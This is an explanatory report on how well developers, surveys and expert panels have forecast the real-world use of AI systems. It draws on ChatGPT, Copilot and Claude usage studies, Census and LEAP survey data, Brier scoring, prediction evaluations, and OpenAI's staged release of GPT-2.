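GPT-5-mini labelled the messages, and no researcher read them. Its input for each message also included up to ten earlier ones, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear without context. To check the labels, OpenAI staff classified 149 messages from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, and compared their labels with the model's. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

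| Question | People with each other | Model with the people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message about work? | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| What is the topic? | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Is the user satisfied? (GPT-5) | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Trends in work use therefore have a fairly solid basis, but people hardly agree with each other about satisfaction. All these figures come from WildChat, whose users may write differently from ChatGPT users.

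Even a good classifier can obscure a change in a rare use. In a hypothetical example, 0.2% of messages concern a medical emergency, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. It would flag about 1.18% of messages as emergencies, roughly six times the true share. If emergencies then doubled to 0.4% of messages, the flagged share would rise only to 1.36%, so a forecaster would see growth of 15% instead of 100%.

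Privacy rules also hide small groups. When Chatterji and colleagues linked messages to occupations, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the data had included 99 anaesthesiologists, they would have appeared only as part of a broader group such as medical professionals. The ranking of work activities omitted seven occupation groups, including construction and production workers. This loss of detail matters to forecasters because a small use can produce most of a system's harmful cases.

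### A year of ChatGPT

OpenAI counted total messages exactly and used the sample to estimate the split between work and other use. The table shows messages per day on consumer accounts.

| Use | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Everything else | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

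Work use more than tripled, even as its share of messages fell by 20 percentage points. A forecaster in June 2024 who correctly guessed the next year's total but assumed that the mix would stay the same would have predicted 1,235 million work messages a day, 72% too high.

The mix of topics also changed in the year to July 2025. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help, which includes programming and mathematics, fell from 12% to about 5%. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, stayed near 29%. A developer who assumed no change would have forecast practical guidance well, but had no obvious way to know in advance which category would stay stable.

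The logs also correct impressions from public discussion. Marc Zao-Sanders collected examples from forums and articles and estimated that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. In the ChatGPT sample, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Chatterji and colleagues think his sources were unrepresentative. This is plausible because people have more reason to post about a chatbot that consoled them than about one that helped them edit an email.

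### Change within cohorts

Chatterji and colleagues divided users into cohorts by sign-up date to see whether the work share fell because new users had different interests or because existing users changed their habits. Newer cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages, but that share also rose within every cohort, and among people who had joined by mid-2024 it stayed close to the share for all users. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the fall in the work share came mainly from changes within cohorts.

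The overall share is an average over cohorts:

$$\text{non-work share} = \sum_{\text{cohorts}} \left(\text{cohort's share of messages} \times \text{non-work share in that cohort}\right)$$

The non-work share of messages could rise from 53% to 73% in either of two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, existing users stay at 53%, but new users, whose messages are 83% non-work, come to send two thirds of all messages. In the second, there are no new users, and every existing user goes from 53% to 73%.

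The first history is much easier to forecast. The company can measure what newcomers do in their first weeks, estimate how many more will join, and give newcomers' conversations more weight when it replays old conversations. It also knows that the share cannot pass 83% unless someone's habits change. In the second history, reweighting doesn't help, even with a perfect forecast of who signs up, because no group in last year's records behaves the way everyone will behave next year. A staged release has the same weakness, since the company learns only what its first users do at first.

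ChatGPT use changed within cohorts, and older cohorts don't reliably show how newer ones will change because they didn't all follow the same path after joining. Newer cohorts had a higher share of non-work use than the oldest cohort, which would have had the highest share if people moved away from work use only as they gained experience. New features may also have changed everyone's habits at once, and later cohorts may have contained different kinds of people. Logs alone can't fully separate these causes from the effect of experience, because a user's time on the service always equals the current date minus the sign-up date.

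Some of the change may also come from work messages moving out of the sample. If an employer buys a business plan, its staff's work messages are no longer counted, and the non-work share of their cohorts rises even if nobody's habits have changed. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved in a similar way, to the API and to coding agents. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because messages per active user grew in every cohort while the non-work share rose, so people were sending more non-work messages than before.

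Microsoft's records point to the opposite mechanism, a change in who uses the system. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 200,000 US conversations with the company's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. In the first month, 20 kinds of user goal covered three quarters of activity, and by the last month it took 28. But a different analysis of Copilot over the same period found that individual users narrowed their range of tasks, so Tomlinson and colleagues think a changing pool of users probably drove the growth in variety. Their study measured variety and the previous one measured the work share, but a forecaster still can't assume either mechanism without breaking the records down by user.

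### Reversals in the Claude data

Anthropic's Economic Index has tracked how people use Claude since early 2025. It sorts conversations by the tasks listed in O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database of what each occupation does. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January report, found that the ten most common tasks' share of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, rose from 21% in January 2025 to 23% in August and 24% in November. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March report, found that the share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a rise.

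Coding work was moving from Claude.ai to the API, largely through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over the same period, coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. The winter break and the move of coding work both lowered the same statistic, but the effect of the break would reverse within weeks, while the move might last for years.

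The share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a task with little back-and-forth also reversed, rising from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then falling to 32% in November. Anthropic concluded that users were delegating more over time, but that the August spike had overstated how quickly. It suggested that new features, including memory and file creation, might have encouraged people to work more collaboratively again.

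Until mid-2026, each report relied on about a week of conversations. Anthropic sampled continuously for its June report and found variation that the earlier reports had missed. Personal use of Claude's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That is twice the seven-point rise in personal use between November and February. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A full week of data includes both weekdays and the weekend, but a forecaster with only one week can't tell a seasonal peak from the start of a trend.

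### Experience and success

Forecasters also want to know whether users get better at using a system. If they do, people will accomplish more with the same model in a year, even without an update, and the way experienced users work with it today suggests how newer users will work with it later.

In the March report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Some of that gap could arise because experienced users bring tasks that Claude does well. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal matters, the gap was about 4 points.

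These controls make it unlikely that the choice of task explains the whole difference, but they do not hold the person constant. Early adopters may have been more technically skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. In an invented example, half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 80% of the time, for an average of 70%. If half of the weaker group leaves within six months, the average among those who remain is 73.3%, even though no one's success rate has changed. The increase of more than 3 points is about the size of the gap that Anthropic found.

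Anthropic acknowledges that it had no data on people who had already stopped using Claude, and that it observed everyone in the same week, so it could not track whether individuals improved. To separate learning from selection, it would need to follow the same people from sign-up, including those who leave, and compare their success on similar tasks over time. An experiment that taught prompting techniques to a random group would be better still, though it would measure the effect of teaching rather than practice.

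The measure of success is also weak, because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Experienced users may write clearer requests, which would make success easier to recognise as well as to achieve. Human checks of the classifier that Microsoft used for task completion found low agreement among people and between people and the model. Anthropic uses a different classifier, but success is just as hard to judge from a transcript. A forecaster could reasonably expect users to improve somewhat with experience, but should not treat 4 points as the measured effect.

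### New models and new products

In these records, the clearest response to a launch followed a new feature, the image generation that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. The share of messages about images and other media spiked in April, then fell but stayed above its earlier level. Chatterji and colleagues report that this share rose from 2% to just over 7% over the year. A forecast based on the first weeks after the launch would have overestimated later use, while using only the months before it would have led to an underestimate.

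Claude Code moved existing coding work from Claude.ai to the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Someone with only the Claude.ai records might have concluded that people were losing interest in AI for coding.

The product also affects how much people delegate. For the June report, a classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they wanted the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, far more often, but the difference was still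 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. People who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate, so moving a chat user to Claude Code might have a smaller effect than these differences suggest.

There is less evidence about the effect of new models. The February sample came three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coincided with the release of Opus 4.6, yet almost every task in it had appeared in an earlier sample. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed close to 49%. These results could mean that people mostly give better models more of the same work, but they could also reflect the classifier, which must choose from O\*NET's list of tasks in existing occupations and so will label a new use as an existing task.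 The winter break and the new sign-ups also fall between the two samples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either model.

Users send harder work to stronger models when they have a choice. Among paying Claude.ai users, Opus handled 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The share of a task going to Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in the API for each extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do that task. A developer that replays average conversations with a new top model may therefore test it on easier work than users will give it.

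### Checking a 2023 forecast

The best-known early forecast of where language models would be useful came from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They asked, for each of about 19,000 tasks in O\*NET, whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 each sorted the tasks into three groups:

- no exposure, if a model would not save that much time
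- direct exposure, if a model alone would
- exposure with added software, if a model would do so only with tools that someone could build around it

About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. With added software, the share rose to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. Most of the predicted potential thus depended on software around the model, much of which did not exist yet. For their main measure, Eloundou and colleagues counted directly exposed tasks in full and software-dependent tasks at half weight. On that measure, 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were.

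The study was a conditional forecast of what would be feasible, and it explicitly did not predict when people would adopt the technology. It covered only paid work, which by mid-2025 made up about a quarter of messages on consumer ChatGPT, so a developer who used the study to forecast all use would have missed most of it.

Within paid work, its ratings predicted well which tasks people would use AI for. In March 2026, the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared those ratings with Claude usage in four Economic Index reports. The table shows their results beside the share of tasks that the human raters put in each group.

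| Rating in 2023 | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude usage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure | 15% | 68% |
| Exposure with added software | 32% | 29% |
| No exposure | 53% | 3% |

Tasks that the raters considered exposed received 97% of use, compared with the 47% they would have received if people had spread their use evenly over all tasks. The average directly exposed task received about 80 times as much use as the average task rated as having no exposure. Software-dependent tasks received slightly less than an even share, perhaps because companies were still building the software, or because work done inside other products doesn't appear in Claude's chat logs.

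Tomlinson and colleagues found a similar match across occupations. They gave each occupation *i* a score for how applicable Copilot was to its work activities *j*:

$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

Here *f* is the activity's share of Copilot use, *c* is how often Copilot completed the task, *s* is how often it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity, and *w* is the activity's importance to the occupation. The first term is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. The scores had an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 predictions, so a straight line through the predictions would explain just over half of the variation in the scores. The main errors were in information work, where the predictions underestimated AI's relevance to occupations such as proofreading and software development.

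This match concerns which jobs AI is relevant to, and is weak evidence of how much anyone uses it. An activity passes the threshold whether it accounts for 5% of Copilot use or 0.05%, so use of Copilot for a popular activity could double without raising any score. The score also doesn't show who is using Copilot. Proofreading gets a high score because people ask Copilot to correct their text, whether or not any professional proofreader does.

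Massenkoff and McCrory found a large gap between feasible and actual use. Their "observed exposure" measure estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. For computer and mathematical jobs, the feasibility measure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Some individual occupations came closer, such as computer programmers at 75%, while 30% of workers had jobs with no observed exposure.

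Part of the gap between what models can do and what people use them for is real. In 2023, raters judged that a model could speed up authorising drug refills and sending the prescription details to pharmacies, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do this. The law, a pharmacy's software or the need for a person to check the result can stop people from using a capability that a model has.

Another part comes from how Anthropic calculates the number. Observed exposure covers only work-related use of Claude, so it leaves out ChatGPT and Copilot. It also ignores tasks below a minimum frequency and gives half weight to tasks that people do with Claude rather than delegate to it. Programmers who worked with Claude on two thirds of their tasks and delegated none would score only 33%. In a later Anthropic survey, Claude users also estimated that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed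 figure for their occupations.

Observed exposure also isn't an independent test of the 2023 forecast, because it counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible. If people began using Claude for a task rated as infeasible, that task's observed exposure would stay at zero. The 3% of usage in the "no exposure" group is more useful for finding tasks that were wrongly rated as infeasible, although some of it is probably misclassified conversations.

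The forecast was less accurate on wages. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. In the Copilot data, the correlation between applicability and wages was only 0.13. Tomlinson and colleagues think earlier studies may have found a stronger link partly because those studies did not weight occupations by number of workers. But in Anthropic's data, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure. Claude's heavy use for coding may explain some of that difference.

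Feasibility ratings therefore predict well which tasks people will use a deployed system for, and a developer could use them to decide which tasks to test first. They are poor predictors of each task's share of use, so the developer would still need records from a similar product to estimate it.

### What company logs leave out

Usage records from even a similar product can be misleading. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but about a third of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. The second figure leaves out personal use, which exaggerates the contrast, but the two services also attract different users. A company launching its first coding agent would get a very poor estimate of how people will use it from ChatGPT's consumer records.

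The ChatGPT study excludes business plans, and the Copilot study covers a free consumer chatbot. Anthropic's data includes API traffic, but only what customers send to Anthropic directly. It omits companies that buy access through a cloud provider, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers. These gaps matter most for forecasts about agents, because businesses run much of their automated work through the channels these records omit.

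Outsiders can check only part of this work. OpenAI published most of its classifier instructions, though not those for judging satisfaction, and labelled 100,000 WildChat messages for other researchers to inspect. Microsoft released its scores for activities and occupations, and Anthropic releases aggregate data with its reports. Anthropic has also let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude usage through its privacy-preserving system. But nobody outside these companies can draw a new sample of the original conversations or test how often a classifier mislabelled them. Each company also chooses which questions to study and when to publish.

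The methods for measuring use keep changing. Anthropic changed its sampling in the June report and added a classifier to identify what each conversation produces, because chat transcripts no longer captured much of what people did with Claude. Claude Code splits one programming job into many small API calls, and the classifier may label each call as a separate task. Switching from chat to Claude Code can therefore make coding look more varied even if the programmer is building the same software.

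The records rarely show what people did after a conversation, and they don't show when someone switches services. If a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Claude, coding falls in OpenAI's records and rises in Anthropic's, and neither company can tell that the total has stayed the same.

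## Surveys and expert forecasts

Unlike one company's logs, a survey can cover every AI service its respondents use. Surveys can also include people who don't use AI yet, and forecasting panels estimate future use. All of these results are judgements, so their value depends on how good people's judgement has been on similar questions.

### What workers report

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about which tasks they use generative AI for. In 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used it, but in most, fewer than half did. People who did similar work differed in how many tasks they used it for. Ratings of how much AI could help with a job, like those in Eloundou and colleagues (2023), explained only about half of the variation in use across workers.

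The survey also corrects a bias in chat logs. Bick and colleagues found that measures built from logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A nurse and a lawyer who each ask a chatbot to shorten a paragraph look the same in the logs, but in a survey each can name their job. Surveys are less reliable when people forget what they did or prefer not to admit it.

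In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey of a random sample of Claude users, excluding those with fewer than five recent sessions, and matched about 9,700 respondents to up to 20 of their sessions each. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months, by choosing one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Almost 6 in 10 chose a higher band for 12 months ahead than for now, and over 35% expected AI to be able to do most of their work by then.

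Respondents' estimates for the present were higher than the observed exposure Anthropic calculates from its logs. Anthropic concluded that people use AI for more than it had thought. But the survey question was about what AI *could* do, so part of the gap may be work that people could give to AI but don't. Anthropic also notes that the survey reached heavier users, and that nobody does every task listed for their occupation.

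Respondents expected about the same increase whatever their occupation, experience or country's income. Anthropic compares this to a rising tide that lifts AI's abilities everywhere. It could also mean that respondents applied a general impression of AI progress to their own jobs, in which case a developer can't use their answers to work out which uses will grow fastest. The sample was also unusual, with about 30% of respondents in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% women.

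Anthropic could use the linked logs to check whether the people who expected AI to take on more of their work went on to delegate more of it. This would be a better test than asking the same people again after a year, which would compare one opinion with another.

### The Census Bureau's question to firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The bureau used to ask about AI use "in producing goods or services", which was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025, it began asking about use "in any business function" instead (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

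Measured business AI adoption nearly doubled to 18% after the Census Bureau reworded its survey question, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, which sells finance software to businesses, argues that the old question was unclear to software companies and missed firms that used AI only for work such as accounting or customer service. Most of the jump presumably came from the new wording, since actual adoption is unlikely to have nearly doubled so quickly.

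A forecast made early in 2025 that 10% of firms would use AI by the end of the year would probably have looked about right under the survey question's old wording. The new wording makes that forecast look far too low and a reckless forecast of 18% look perfect. Forecasters can guard against this by recording the exact question that will settle the forecast. Linking the old series to the new one would require answers to both versions of the question from similar firms in the same weeks.

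Survey results depend as much on what is counted as on how the questions are worded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when firms were weighted by employment, because larger firms were more likely to use it. Neither figure measures how many employees use AI or what they do with it. A firm where one person tried a chatbot counts the same as a firm of the same size that uses one for all its customer service.

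Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched those plans. Research described by the trade site TechInformed found that adoption first fell short of firms' expectations, then exceeded them, and came close to them by late 2025. The researchers thought firms might be learning to judge where AI is useful, but wanted a longer record before concluding that.

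Forecasts from the new question have had less time to be tested. Around the turn of 2026, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's measurements through 3 May, before the six months had ended, ranged from 17% to 20%. Firms also have an advantage over a developer, because they are predicting their own decisions.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed the same group of AI experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP. The first three surveys had 339 expert respondents: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI also put the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and 60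 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics.

Each survey has five or six questions with background figures and rules for deciding the outcome. The median expert spent 44 minutes on one survey. To forecast a quantity, panelists usually give three numbers, including a median and a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and FRI also rewards accuracy.

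The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI every day for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%. That forecast is compatible with the small share of such messages in ChatGPT's records, because someone who asks for comfort once a day and sends fifty other messages counts as a daily user but adds little to that share.

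Panelists forecasting the share of work hours assisted by AI were given a faulty starting point of 2% for November 2024. The economists behind that figure later revised it to a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and FRI now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the panel's results, the experts forecast 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The 2025 forecast was double the original 2024 figure but implied no growth from the revised one. The FRED Blog, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows the share of assisted hours rising steadily, so the 2025 forecast was probably too low, though the wide range for 2024 leaves some doubt.

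Psychologists call this pull towards a starting number anchoring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and sensitivity to how a question is framed. LEAP has had some of these problems too. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on FRI's lists took part. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories were underrepresented. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found little change, though reweighting can only correct for differences that were recorded.

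The framing problem arose when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel about the overall pace of AI progress and offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* objected that panelists could not reject all three. The question also asked them to predict how the panel would describe the world in 2030, rather than what the world would be like. FRI revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers, according to comments below *Introducing LEAP*.

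A single median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Across the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own doubt. This matters to a developer planning for the 18% forecast, because the median expert saw a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 9%.

LEAP surveys also cover AI's consequences. In a 2026 survey, 68.4% of experts and 50.9% of superforecasters expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It will be hard to tell who was right because there is no agreed measure of that ability and many other things affect it.

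### Scoring forecasts

For questions with a clear outcome, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* that someone gave to an event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An earlier FRI contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, offers an example. Participants forecast how well AI would do on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened. Treating each result as an event that occurred gives these scores:

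| Benchmark | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.618 | 9.3% | 0.823 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 0.563 | 7.2% | 0.861 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.319 | 20.1% | 0.638 |
| Average | | 0.500 | | 0.774 |

On MATH, for instance, the experts' score is (0.214 − 1)², or 0.618. Both groups did much worse than someone answering 50% each time. However, AI surprised almost everyone on these three questions, probably because of the same advances in language models. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and clearly beat educated members of the public, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports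 that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on a different set of questions.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying it won't happen. But the score barely distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones when the behaviour is rare. If a system misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a forecast of zero and a forecast of 10 get scores that differ by about 0.00000001 per conversation. Under the logarithmic score, which Williams and colleagues used for deployment simulation, the forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty as soon as one case appeared.

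LEAP's experts also underestimated capability. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A reader commented below the article that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of the 15 problems, and that the four best earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecast was still too low, but by less than the percentages suggest.

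### Errors about capability and errors about use

A survey run by the website AI Digest suggests that it would be a mistake for a developer to correct for this by raising the experts' forecasts of use as well. The survey asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting very rapid AI progress, for their forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

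| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

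These forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Revenue is only a rough measure of use, since it also depends on prices and leaves out people who pay nothing. Still, the result shows that forecasters can be right about what AI will be able to do and badly wrong about how much people will pay to use it. These forecasters also overestimated public concern.

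How much people use a system depends on what it can do and what share of that they use it for, so errors in forecasting the two can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do 20% of office tasks and people to use it for half of those, or 10% of all office tasks. If AI turns out to be able to do 40% and people use it for a quarter of those, the 10% forecast is still correct. Correcting only the error about capability would raise the forecast to 20%, twice the actual figure.

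Forecasts of use also suffer from old data. Anyone can look up the latest benchmark score, but figures on use arrive late and researchers may revise them. The AI Digest survey gave participants a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the correct figure by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The old figure explains only part of the error, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. LEAP's question about work hours had a similar problem. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's effects so that forecasters have better trends to extend.

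### Lists of imagined uses and harms

Panels answer questions that someone has already thought of, so researchers also ask people to imagine uses and harms that nobody has listed.

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required researchers to describe how their work might affect society. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of these statements by topic, such as bias, privacy and jobs, and by how specific and certain they were. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write short scenarios about generative AI in the news, then used the scenarios to map possible harms and compare what each group noticed or overlooked.

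Software can prompt developers to consider how their applications might be used. Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reads the prompt a developer is writing for a new application and shows news reports of related AI incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest uses, the people they might affect, and possible harms. In a test with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight.

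These studies measured which harms people could imagine, but none checked whether those harms later occurred. Checking would require two figures: the share of later harms that had been listed, and the share of listed harms that occurred. If a developer lists 200 possible harms, and the list includes 9 of the 10 that users report in the following year, it anticipated 90% of the reported harms. But only 4.5% of the listed harms occurred, so the list gave little help in deciding where to put safeguards. The developer also can't compute a Brier score for the list without adding a probability and a date to each entry.

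Experts could supply those probabilities through the Delphi method, in which they answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI. The method is designed to bring experts closer to agreement, which doesn't guarantee that they are right.

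### Prediction evaluations

Forecasts about a released system can take years to check. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan proposes a quicker test of whether a developer understands its own model. In a prediction evaluation, the developer sees the results of some tests and must predict the results of others it hasn't run.

Chan's main example is a regulator that must approve high-risk models before release. The developer submits its model and test results, and the regulator writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The regulator describes these tests in detail, prevents the developer from running them, and asks it to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each. The regulator then compares the predictions with the actual results. A developer that does little better than chance has shown it can't tell how its test results will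 carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

The new tests could also give the model tools that it lacked in the first set. For example, a developer might test its model without web search, then predict how it will perform with web search. That would directly test the skill a developer needs when a system gains new tools after release. But Chan distinguishes the conditions a model will meet in the real world from its behaviour under those conditions, and his proposal tests only predictions of behaviour. Even a perfect score would not show that a developer can predict how many people will use the system for medical advice.

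In Chan's example, chance means 50% accuracy, but a developer that answers "no" every time will be right 90% of the time if the model fails 90 of 100 tests. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. The regulator could also ask both for probabilities and compare their Brier scores.

Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the effort. A developer that doubts its results could run more tests instead, and if the model keeps behaving safely, it may not matter that nobody predicted the details. This objection is strongest where tests are realistic and easy to run, and weaker for situations that a developer can't reproduce before release, where it has to rely on its understanding of the model. Chan also worries that everyone may be about equally bad at such predictions, in which case a developer's score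 would be of little use for judging that developer.

If regulators used the scores, developers would adapt their predictions to them. Underestimating a dangerous ability can do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might punish underestimates more heavily. Developers could then protect themselves by predicting that their models will succeed at everything. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction and penalising developers that repeatedly overestimate.

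## Case reports from staged releases and launches

Chan's proposal tests a developer's predictions before release. In a case report, a developer looks back on a release and describes what it expected, what happened, and sometimes why the two differed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such reports since 2019, most of them about staged releases.

A staged release gives the developer and others time to prepare for problems, and lets the developer see early on what people ask for instead of guessing. How much the developer learns depends on who gets access, for how long, and whether it can see what they do.

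### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not appear

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It also lists the useful applications OpenAI expected: writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. OpenAI didn't estimate how likely each use was or what share of total use it would make up, but it wrote down its expectations before releasing the full model, which few developers have done.

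OpenAI then published larger and larger versions over nine months. According to the company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Partners at four universities and institutes could examine the full model before its public release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions.

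| Month in 2019 | Version published | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people rated text from the full GPT-2 model only 0.19 points more credible, on a 10-point scale, than text from the next-largest version. This made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, so OpenAI had been right about what the model could do.

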